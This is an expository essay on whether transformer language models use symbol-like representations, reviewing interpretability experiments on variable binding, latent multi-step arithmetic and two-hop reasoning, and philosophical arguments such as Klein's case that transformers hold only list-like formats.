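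Exoo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for part of this order. In a simplified model where addition already works, the first training update on problems with one variable mainly strengthens the match between a name in the question and the same name in an assignment. Retrieving the right number improves the answer immediately, because the feed-forward network can already use it.

The researchers left about 30% of all pairs of numbers out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c = 1, c + 3" was too. The trained network solved 99.4% of the problems with missing pairs, and 99.6% of problems that put variables in positions they had never occupied in training. In other runs, the network needed to train on at least a quarter of all pairs to generalise to the rest. For sums of two variables, it also needed about one such problem for every five with plain numbers.

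This is good evidence that the network reuses intermediate results, though only once. It computes the sum in its last layer, so it can't use the sum in another calculation. The combined vector also doesn't seem to record which number came first. Addition doesn't need that information, but to subtract, the network would need something like Smolensky's roles to track which number came first.

### Arithmetic in several steps

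Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, looked for intermediate results in longer calculations. They used transformers trained on a large collection of school-style mathematics problems, with only the final answers given. If such a network evaluates (8 + 4) / 3 in parts, the vector at the plus sign might represent 12 and the vector at the division sign 4. Two problems with similar sums should then have similar vectors at the plus sign.

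In a standard transformer, the distance between two vectors at an operator had a correlation of 0.31 with the difference between the corresponding partial results, compared with 0.17 for the results of other operators in the same problem. In a variant designed to use Smolensky's roles, vectors at the division sign seemed to track the sum in the first layer and the result of the division in later layers.

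These correlations are modest, and Russin and colleagues didn't intervene on the vectors to test whether the networks used them. The networks also did much worse on problems with larger numbers or more terms. A network that fully separated the steps should have been able to solve those problems.

More recently, Anthropic's researchers studied Claude Opus 4.5 as it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The direction for 21 becomes the most active about 71% of the way through the layers, the direction for 42 slightly later, and the direction for 49 only in the last layers. The researchers then swapped states between runs and found that each result affected the answer at the depth where it had appeared.

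Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer, while another determines its last digit exactly. If the first path puts the answer in the nineties and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the usual method of carrying a 1.

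In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and others went further and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". On their account, neurons respond to narrow numerical patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and promote answers that fit. No single neuron produces the answer, but many together usually produce the right one. This would also explain why Sutter, Yao and colleagues could delete the supposed carry from a Llama model with little effect on its additions.

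These findings are compatible with a model computing 21, 42 and 49 in sequence, because it could still use many narrow rules to get from each result to the next. Its computation would then be symbolic in how the steps connect, but much less so within each step.

### When the second step comes too late

Gallistel and King's adder can add a third number by running again. A transformer can't do this within a single pass, because each layer runs once, in a fixed order. Suppose a model works out "Texas" in layer 20 but retrieves the capitals of states in layers 10 to 18. Then "Texas" comes too late to be used in retrieving the capital, even though the model has the knowledge for both steps.

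In 2024, Eden Biran and others reported evidence that a model can get a two-step question wrong because it has too few layers to finish both steps, even though it can do each one. They took questions that a model had got wrong, copied an internal state from a later layer back to an earlier one, and let the model continue from there. This often produced the right answer.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related failure. The researchers trained models, including GPT-4o and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, on invented facts, so the answers could not have appeared in earlier training. Without writing down the first result, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. If they had a general ability to chain any two facts they knew, they should have succeeded in both cases.

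A model can get around the limit on layers by writing down the intermediate result. Once "Texas" is part of the text, the next pass takes it in at the first layer, so all the model's mechanisms can use it. Anthropic's 2026 experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost no two-step questions right. The same kind of removal harmed its answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

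### How many steps do current models manage?

Published scores have risen quickly. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported results for questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
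|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so this ability doesn't always improve with each new version. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are probably no longer the best.

Having to answer in one pass still limits models. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests models that make a decision without generating any text. Open models with 27 billion parameters decided correctly on 62–70% of the problems that needed intermediate reasoning, and most of their errors were on these problems. Building the one-pass model from a model that had learned to reason in writing made no clear difference.

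Some of the limit is mathematical. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) bound what a transformer can do in one pass when each step of a task depends on the one before. They also imply that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens, and that letting the model produce meaningless filler first doesn't help. Two or three steps can be well within this bound, but a long program with many dependent steps may not be.

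In 2023, Nouha Dziri and others argued that transformers don't work through multi-step problems step by step. They described each problem as a graph of smaller calculations and proposed that a transformer matches parts of the graph to pieces memorised from training. At the time, leading models failed at multiplying longer numbers and at larger logic puzzles, as this account predicts. Current models do far better, and the swaps show that at least some of them use intermediate results, so the claim no longer holds for transformers in general.

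The better scores alone wouldn't have shown this, since a larger model trained on more text may also have memorised more pieces. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because that name often appeared near the actor's in its training text, or because it is a common answer. They therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The question about Tesla and radon suits such a test much better than the one about Dallas, which would be a poor choice.

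The result in *Assign and Add* is harder to explain by memorised pieces, because the network's training data did not contain the missing pairs of numbers in any form. The data did contain many other problems with the same structure, so the experiment shows that the network could apply a familiar procedure to new pairs, but not that it could combine the steps in a new way.

### Several mechanisms at once

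Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recommend asking which mechanisms handle a particular task, instead of whether language models as a class have general principles or only shallow statistics. A single model can contain memorised text, rough heuristics and compact general procedures, and learning a general procedure doesn't remove the others.

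In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, information about a passage's language reached different outputs by different routes. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have had another source of information about the language that the swap did not affect.

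An experiment on the length of lines of text gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no number words were active inside it. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words became active, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

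By the definitions used so far, the state behind the line breaks could be a signal, since it may only determine when the model starts a new line. The state behind the other two answers is more like a symbol, because the model can use it either to report the number or to work out the number's first letter. This is not quite conclusive, because the method detects only directions that correspond to single tokens, and the model might represent the line length in some other reusable form.

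If models work this way, the question of whether they compute over symbols has no single answer for a whole network, and sometimes not even for a single prompt. In the Dallas case, the two-step route and the shortcut both lead to "Austin", so it's more useful to ask which would determine the answer if they disagreed. A prompt could say that Texas has just moved its capital to Houston, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The shortcut would still favour "Austin", while a model that goes through Texas and uses the new information should say "Houston". Repeating this test with many cities and invented moves would show how often the two-step route determines the answer.

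## Whether the transformer's format is too simple for symbols

The evidence on binding, rules and intermediate results comes from experiments on particular trained networks, but an argument from the transformer's architecture seems to point the other way. In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Klein (2025) argues that a transformer can hold information as a list but not in anything more structured, such as a tree. Klein also assumes that people need more than lists to process language. If so, language models would work differently from people, and would model the body of text they learned from rather than the human ability that produced it.

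Klein archived this paper as a draft, saying that he stood by the general argument but was not entirely happy with the version. In 2026 he contributed to a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. According to Sprevak and Fallon's introduction to the issue, he accepts that language models can represent complex structures, such as causal relations and grammar, but argues that the models' internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours.

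### What a format is

Klein defines a format by what a system can do to a representation and what stays the same when it does so. In an example he borrows from a programming textbook, one operation joins x and y into a pair, another returns the pair's first item, and a third returns the second. If the first item of the pair (x, y) is always x and the second is always y, the system has pairs, however it stores them.

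A list and a set may contain the same words, but a program can sort the list, while a set has no order to change. Adding a word to a list always makes a new list, but adding a word that a set already contains changes nothing. Klein sorts formats into families on this basis:

- Sublinear formats, such as sets, put their items in no order.
- Linear formats, such as lists, put them in a single order.
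- Supralinear formats, such as trees and graphs, have more structure than a single order.

Grammar seems to need a supralinear format. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet", because "to the cabinet" is a phrase inside the subject. Klein cites Noam Chomsky's 1956 argument that models which only go from one word to the next cannot capture syntax.

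Programmers can build complex formats out of simple ones. A common Python package stores a graph in ordinary lookup tables, along with procedures that keep the tables consistent. For instance, adding a link also adds its two end points. A photograph of a graph may carry the same information, but it has no such procedure for adding a link. In *Transformers and the Format of Thought*, the abstract of an earlier talk, Klein contrasts structured representations with the "mere representation of structure" and thinks transformers have only the second.

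### Reordering the tokens

His argument starts with transformers that have no causal mask, such as BERT. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token's vector, and let P be a matrix that puts the rows in a different order. For such a transformer T,

$$T(PX)=P\,T(X)$$

Reordering the input only reorders the output. Klein calls this permutation invariance, though mathematicians usually say "equivariance". The feed-forward networks have the property because they process each row separately. For attention, let $S=XW_Q(XW_K)^{\top}$ be the scores, leaving out the scaling. With the tokens reordered, the scores become

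$$(PXW_Q)(PXW_K)^{\top}=P\,S\,P^{\top}$$

These are the same scores with their rows and columns in the new order. The softmax handles each row separately and ignores the order of the entries within it, so the weights change order in the same way. Multiplying them by the reordered values gives

$$P\,\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,P^{\top}P\,XW_V=P\,\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,XW_V$$

because $P^{\top}P$ cancels out. The result is attention's original output in the new order.

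A transformer without position information that continues "cats eat fish and" with "rats" must also continue "fish eat cats and" with "rats". Real transformers avoid this because each token's vector also carries information about its position. Klein replies that the operations are still as insensitive to order as before. He compares the residual stream to a bag of Scrabble tiles, and in this comparison, adding position vectors is like writing a number on each tile.

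He also compared the vectors in the first GPT model with its original position vectors. The closest match was correct at all nine positions at the input, but at only three after one layer. This shows that position does not stay in its original form, but the model might track order in another form. The lookback experiments found marks for "first" and "second" in the middle layers of a much larger model, and Klein allows that each layer might use a new format.

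### What the mask adds

Most language models have a causal mask. If $X[n]$ is the first n rows of X, then

$$T(X[n])=T(X)[n]$$

The first n outputs depend only on the first n tokens. In the first layer, the vector at position n can depend only on tokens 1 to n. In the second, it can depend only on the first layer's vectors at those positions, which contain no information from later tokens, and the same holds for every subsequent layer. Klein calls this substring invariance. He says it is only approximate in many models, because the length of the text can slightly affect the softmax. With a mask of minus infinity, however, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero, so the invariance is exact.

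A masked transformer without position vectors can still get information about the order of earlier tokens from the mask, provided it has more than one layer. Klein says that it would ignore this order, but that is true only of a single layer. Suppose a head in each layer averages the values at the current token and all earlier ones, and that tokens A, B and C start with the values 6, 0 and 0. The first layer's averages are 6, 3 and 2 for "A B C" and 0, 3 and 2 for "B A C", so the result at C is 2 for both orders. When the second layer averages the first layer's results, it gets 3.67 at C for "A B C" and 1.67 for "B A C".

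### Why Klein stops at lists

Klein accepts that the mask makes the residual stream at least a list, but argues that it is also at most a list. He compares the sentences "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but the reader can only tell which from the later words. A syntax tree would have to represent the word differently in each sentence. In a masked transformer, the vector at "fish" is identical in both because the mask blocks information from later words.

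He then extends the conclusion to unmasked transformers, arguing that they are otherwise so similar to masked ones that they probably work the same way. This step is weak because, without a mask, the vector at "fish" can change when "rod" or "giant" follows, which is what he says a tree requires.

Klein concedes that the argument about masked transformers is not conclusive either. A list could hold a tree if each later position contained the whole structure built so far. But he writes, "I see no obvious mechanisms by which transformers could do this." Every position goes through the same operations, so each would have to be able to support structures of any complexity.

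### Shortcut automata

If transformers only have lists, something else must explain why they are so good at language. Klein's suggestion starts from finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a limited number of states. The sequence of states an automaton goes through also has substring invariance, because further input adds states at the end and doesn't change the earlier ones.

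A transformer produces an output at every position, although only the last one matters when it generates text. Given "when lions eat humans they get a bad", the first GPT model produced "he and their . do a little feeling". Each word is a guess at what follows the text up to that point, such as "feeling" after "get a bad", so together they make a nonsense sentence. Klein thinks the output looks more like a record of an automaton's states than a processed sentence.

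Bingbin Liu and others showed in 2022 that transformers can often compute an automaton's sequence of states without going through the input step by step, using solutions they called shortcuts. For example, one automaton goes to state A when it reads 0, goes to state B when it reads 1, and stays where it is when it reads a dash. For "0 - - 1 -", the states are A, A, A, B, B. An attention head can find all five at once by looking up the latest digit at or before each position.

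Another automaton might switch between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. After reading "1 1 0 1", it is in the odd state. A transformer can average the digits to get 3/4, multiply by the length to count three 1s, and use a feed-forward network to classify 3 as odd. A theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965 implies that a chain of simple machines of roughly these two kinds can reproduce any finite automaton. One kind sets the state regardless of what it was, and the other rearranges the states without merging any.

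Klein argues that a language model learns shortcuts for some automaton that could have produced its training text. That automaton doesn't have to resemble anything in a human head. Klein compares this to butterflies, hummingbirds and honey possums, which aren't closely related but all have long tongues because of the shape of flowers.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* gives some evidence that a transformer trained on next-token prediction learns to represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generates its data, and to update them as it processes more tokens. This fits Klein's account but leaves open how the network organises those states.

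That question matters because a finite automaton can have an enormous number of states. A program with 26 variables, each either unassigned or holding one of ten digits, has 11²⁶ possible states, or about 10²⁷. A network could not learn a separate response to each state, but it could track each variable separately by looking up the latest line that assigns it a digit. Each lookup is a machine of the first kind and also a small memory for one variable. So even if a transformer computes a shortcut, it may do so by binding values to names.

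### Could later positions hold the structure?

Substring invariance doesn't rule out trees, so the strictest reading of Klein's argument can't be right. Klein himself points out that the state records of all automata have this property, and his definition includes automata with a memory. For example, a machine can check brackets by keeping the unclosed ones on a stack. As it reads "( [ ] )", the stack contains "(", then "( [", then "(", then nothing. Later symbols don't alter the record of earlier stacks, yet the machine handles nesting, and parsers build syntax trees in much the same way. Similarly, a person listening to "To fish, you are a giant" can't change what they thought at the second word. They can only revise what they think now, so we should look for the finished analysis at the end of the sentence.

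Each position also doesn't have to contain everything. A program can pair "grey" with "cat", then pair "old" with a reference to the first pair, which stays unchanged. Programmers routinely build large trees this way. Each new pair stores two references however long the text is, so storage at each position doesn't have to grow as Klein supposes.

The binding experiments supply several of the necessary parts. Lookbacks store a reference that attention later follows. Wu and colleagues' network stores a name and a value together at the end of a line, and they conclude that it learned systematic binding "without explicit architectural support". In GPT-OSS, the tensor-product approximations worked best when each token's vector contained information about that token and all earlier ones. This is very close to the possibility that Klein concedes. A single vector has limited room, but people can't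 hold structures of unlimited complexity in mind either, and a vector of 512 numbers can hold 32 fillers exactly if each filler takes 16 numbers.

Klein also argues that none of the transformer's operations gives any two positions a privileged relationship. The operations rescale vectors, multiply them by weights, compare all of them with one another, or add them up. This is true of the architecture before any text goes in, but once there is a text, a close match between a query and a key singles out a pair of positions. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention with several heads can be rewritten as a hypernetwork, a network that sets the weights of another. A small code for each pair of query and key then specifies the operation for that pair.

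Evidence about nested language is more mixed. *Priors in Time* (Lubana et al., 2026) separated language-model activations into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new, and used this method to correctly parse garden-path sentences, whose first words suggest a reading that later words rule out. The activations must therefore contain information about the right reading, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

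Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, review tests in which researchers control what a transformer sees in training. Standard transformers were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but they failed almost completely at new structures, such as deeper nesting of phrases like "on the table in the hall". This is what one would expect if Klein is right. But in 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and others traced some of the failures to accidental features of the test, and the networks did significantly better when those features were removed. Millière and Buckner also cite work that found circuits for subject-verb agreement inside language models.

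Klein could reply that all this concerns what the vectors represent, not their format, just as a photograph can show a graph without being one. His own definition suggests testing whether a network can bind any two items and retrieve them, as it should if it has learned something like pairs. Edits to fillers and roles inside GPT-OSS usually, but not always, had the predicted effect, and language models mix up neighbouring entries in the middle of long lists. Pairs in an ordinary program never fail in these ways. Following references also takes layers, which limits how deep into a tree a single pass can go.

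The binding results therefore supply the kind of mechanism Klein says he can't see, but it is approximate and its depth is limited. The two invariants hold for every set of weights, including random ones, so they can't settle whether this mechanism is good enough to count as a format. Klein's conclusion is persuasive for the format that the architecture guarantees, but it doesn't extend to formats that training adds.

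### The human side of the comparison

Klein's other premise, that people use supralinear formats, is less secure than he suggests. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) survey a large body of evidence on mental representation in *The Best Game in Town*, but they begin by noting that there is no consensus about its format. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* cites David Chalmers's objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument showed a "lack of imagination", because formats unlike language might also support systematic thought.

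There is also a tension in how Klein uses Chomsky's argument. He answers the objection that finite automata are too weak for language by saying that a transformer handles only texts of limited length, whereas Chomsky's argument concerned sentences of unlimited length. But people produce only sentences of limited length too. If automata can therefore still account for transformers, then what people say and write doesn't prove that people need anything more than automata.

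Klein's best answer is that a structured format lets a system do more with fewer resources, which matters for brains because they have to run on very little energy. He suspects that transformers are so general because their designers built in so little structure. Some image transformers, for example, learn to process neighbouring pixels together in their early layers, whereas older image networks had this built in. Klein's argument is a good reason to expect brains and transformers to differ, but that is a weaker claim than that transformers lack the structure altogether.

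### Several formats in one network

The dispute so far assumes that a transformer has one format. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory sees no reason to expect a single format. Natural languages contain names, whole sentences and ways of marking orders, and brains also seem to use several formats.

A tokenizer, for example, might assign "cat" the number 500 and "dog" the number 9,000, and the distance between those numbers means nothing. Other representations have an analogue structure, in which the arrangement of the vehicles mirrors the arrangement of what they represent. The vectors for different amounts to add would fit this description, since they lay along a line in order of size. Mallory reserves the term "structural representation" for cases in which the system also computes with the relations between the vehicles.

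He thinks this is why attention matters. A recurrent network has no operation that compares the vectors of different words. Attention compares them through queries and keys, so it can use information that lies only in how two vectors are related. Those relations are then also representational vehicles, alongside directions in activation space.

Klein includes the same comparison in his list of operations, but he draws the opposite conclusion because the comparison treats every pair of positions alike. Mallory distinguishes a medium, which may vary in many ways, from a format, the variations that the system's operations respond to. By that standard, it is enough that attention responds to the relations. This seems right, since a program's lookup procedure also treats every entry alike. But pluralism alone doesn't show that any of a transformer's formats is symbolic, and each would need separate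 evidence.

### Fuzzy variable binding

Raphaël Millière gives attention an even larger role. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, he argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma leaves out a third possibility. In his view, deep networks can run content-independent computations over representations with constituents, so they don't depend on association alone. They combine vectors through "a form of fuzzy variable binding" that attention makes possible, rather than joining discrete symbols as a classical system does.

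"Fuzzy" fits attention because a head can return a blend of values, mostly the right one with a trace of another.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) develops a similar idea in Smolensky's terms. In its account, queries and keys define roles, values supply fillers, attention retrieves a filler approximately, and the residual stream holds many bound structures superimposed. The paper uses this account to explain why models confuse variables, and proposes adding heads designed for binding. The account is a way of describing the attention formula, whereas Millière's claim also depends on what trained networks do.

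Millière and Buckner are more cautious. They call the mechanism that Wu's group found a clear case of non-content-specific computation, but leave open whether it amounts to a classical architecture. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set one demanding standard, which requires representations with a language-like structure and a rule that preserves truth because of its logical form. Nobody has shown that the network's vectors and operations meet this standard.

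They also describe a result that fuzzy binding alone doesn't explain. Language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable, such as "penguins fly" from "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds". The circuit itself may still be working correctly in such cases. People make similar mistakes, so these errors don't distinguish language models from human reasoners.

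### What is left for symbolic accounts

Griffiths and colleagues use the psychologist David Marr's levels of analysis to separate two things a symbolic theory might describe. At the computational level, a theory describes the problem a system solves and what a good solution would be. At the algorithmic level, it describes the steps and representations the system uses. For example, aerodynamics can explain why birds can fly without describing feathers and muscles.

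They keep symbols at the computational level. Networks show symbol-like abilities after training on text, code and mathematics, which all come from symbolic systems, so those systems help explain what the networks have learned to approximate. They argue against the old behavioural evidence at the algorithmic level. Novel syntactic structure used to count as evidence for symbols, and about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

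Their argument removes a reason for believing in symbols without showing that there are none. They say that a case for symbols at the algorithmic level now needs new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. The circuits for binding and abstract rules are such evidence. Griffiths and colleagues warn that these circuits are often brittle, and give the example of one that completes "John gave a drink to" but fails after small changes in syntax. They also note that people learn language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, whereas large models use trillions. Explaining how people learn from so few words may still require a symbolic theory.

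*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that exact symbols are found mainly outside the head or the network, in equations and programs. It traces this view to connectionist work of the 1980s, which held that people are better at recognising patterns than at logic, and so write problems down in a form that makes each step an easy pattern to recognise. The essay adds that professional mathematicians publish flawed proofs surprisingly often, which would be odd if they thought with an exact symbol system.

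This account explains why written steps help both people and models, but we still need to explain what happens inside the person or model. Someone using an equation has to recognise x as the same symbol on the next line and substitute the same value for it each time. A network that does this reliably for new symbols has some of the abilities that internal symbols were supposed to explain, even if the full calculation is written out.

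### What each position predicts

Few of these authors state their views as predictions for experiments, so the following table is partly an interpretation.

| Position | What one should find |
|---|---|
| Klein | Success depends on shortcuts for familiar kinds of text, and no general operation works on nested structures |
| Mallory | Different parts of the same model use different formats, and blocking comparisons between positions removes some content from use |
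| Millière | The same binding operation works for new items, with errors that grow as the items become harder to tell apart |
| Griffiths and colleagues | A symbolic theory predicts what a network approximates but misses some of its errors, and the abilities weaken without training on symbolic data |
| *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* | Writing steps down helps most where exactness matters, and practice without writing leaves some errors |

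Several of these predictions are compatible. A model could use shortcuts for common sentences, bind values to variables approximately when it reads a program, and do better still when it writes out its calculation. Failures on long inputs don't show which position is right, because a limited number of layers would cause them under any of the positions.

Some of the remaining disagreement is only about the word "symbol". Klein and Millière agree that language models represent grammatical structure, and neither thinks the models contain a classical symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues call the processes in neural networks subsymbolic, but also say that researchers can interpret some of the networks' representations as implementing forms of symbol processing. The essay on mathematics mostly uses "symbol" for classical systems, but its author adds in a footnote that symbols are subjective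 and a matter of degree. On that usage, a binding that works 90% of the time could be largely symbolic. Someone who reserves the word for exact systems would disagree, but would expect the same experimental results.

Whether models build and use nested structures is an empirical question. Suppose a model reads "The box is in the car. The bottle is in the box." A researcher then changes the model's internal record of the box's location from the car to a shed, and asks where the bottle is. If the bottle's record refers to the box, the answer should change to the shed. If the model has copied "car" into the bottle's record, the answer should still be the car. Repeating this with containers nested more deeply than in training would test Klein's claim much more directly than the invariants do.
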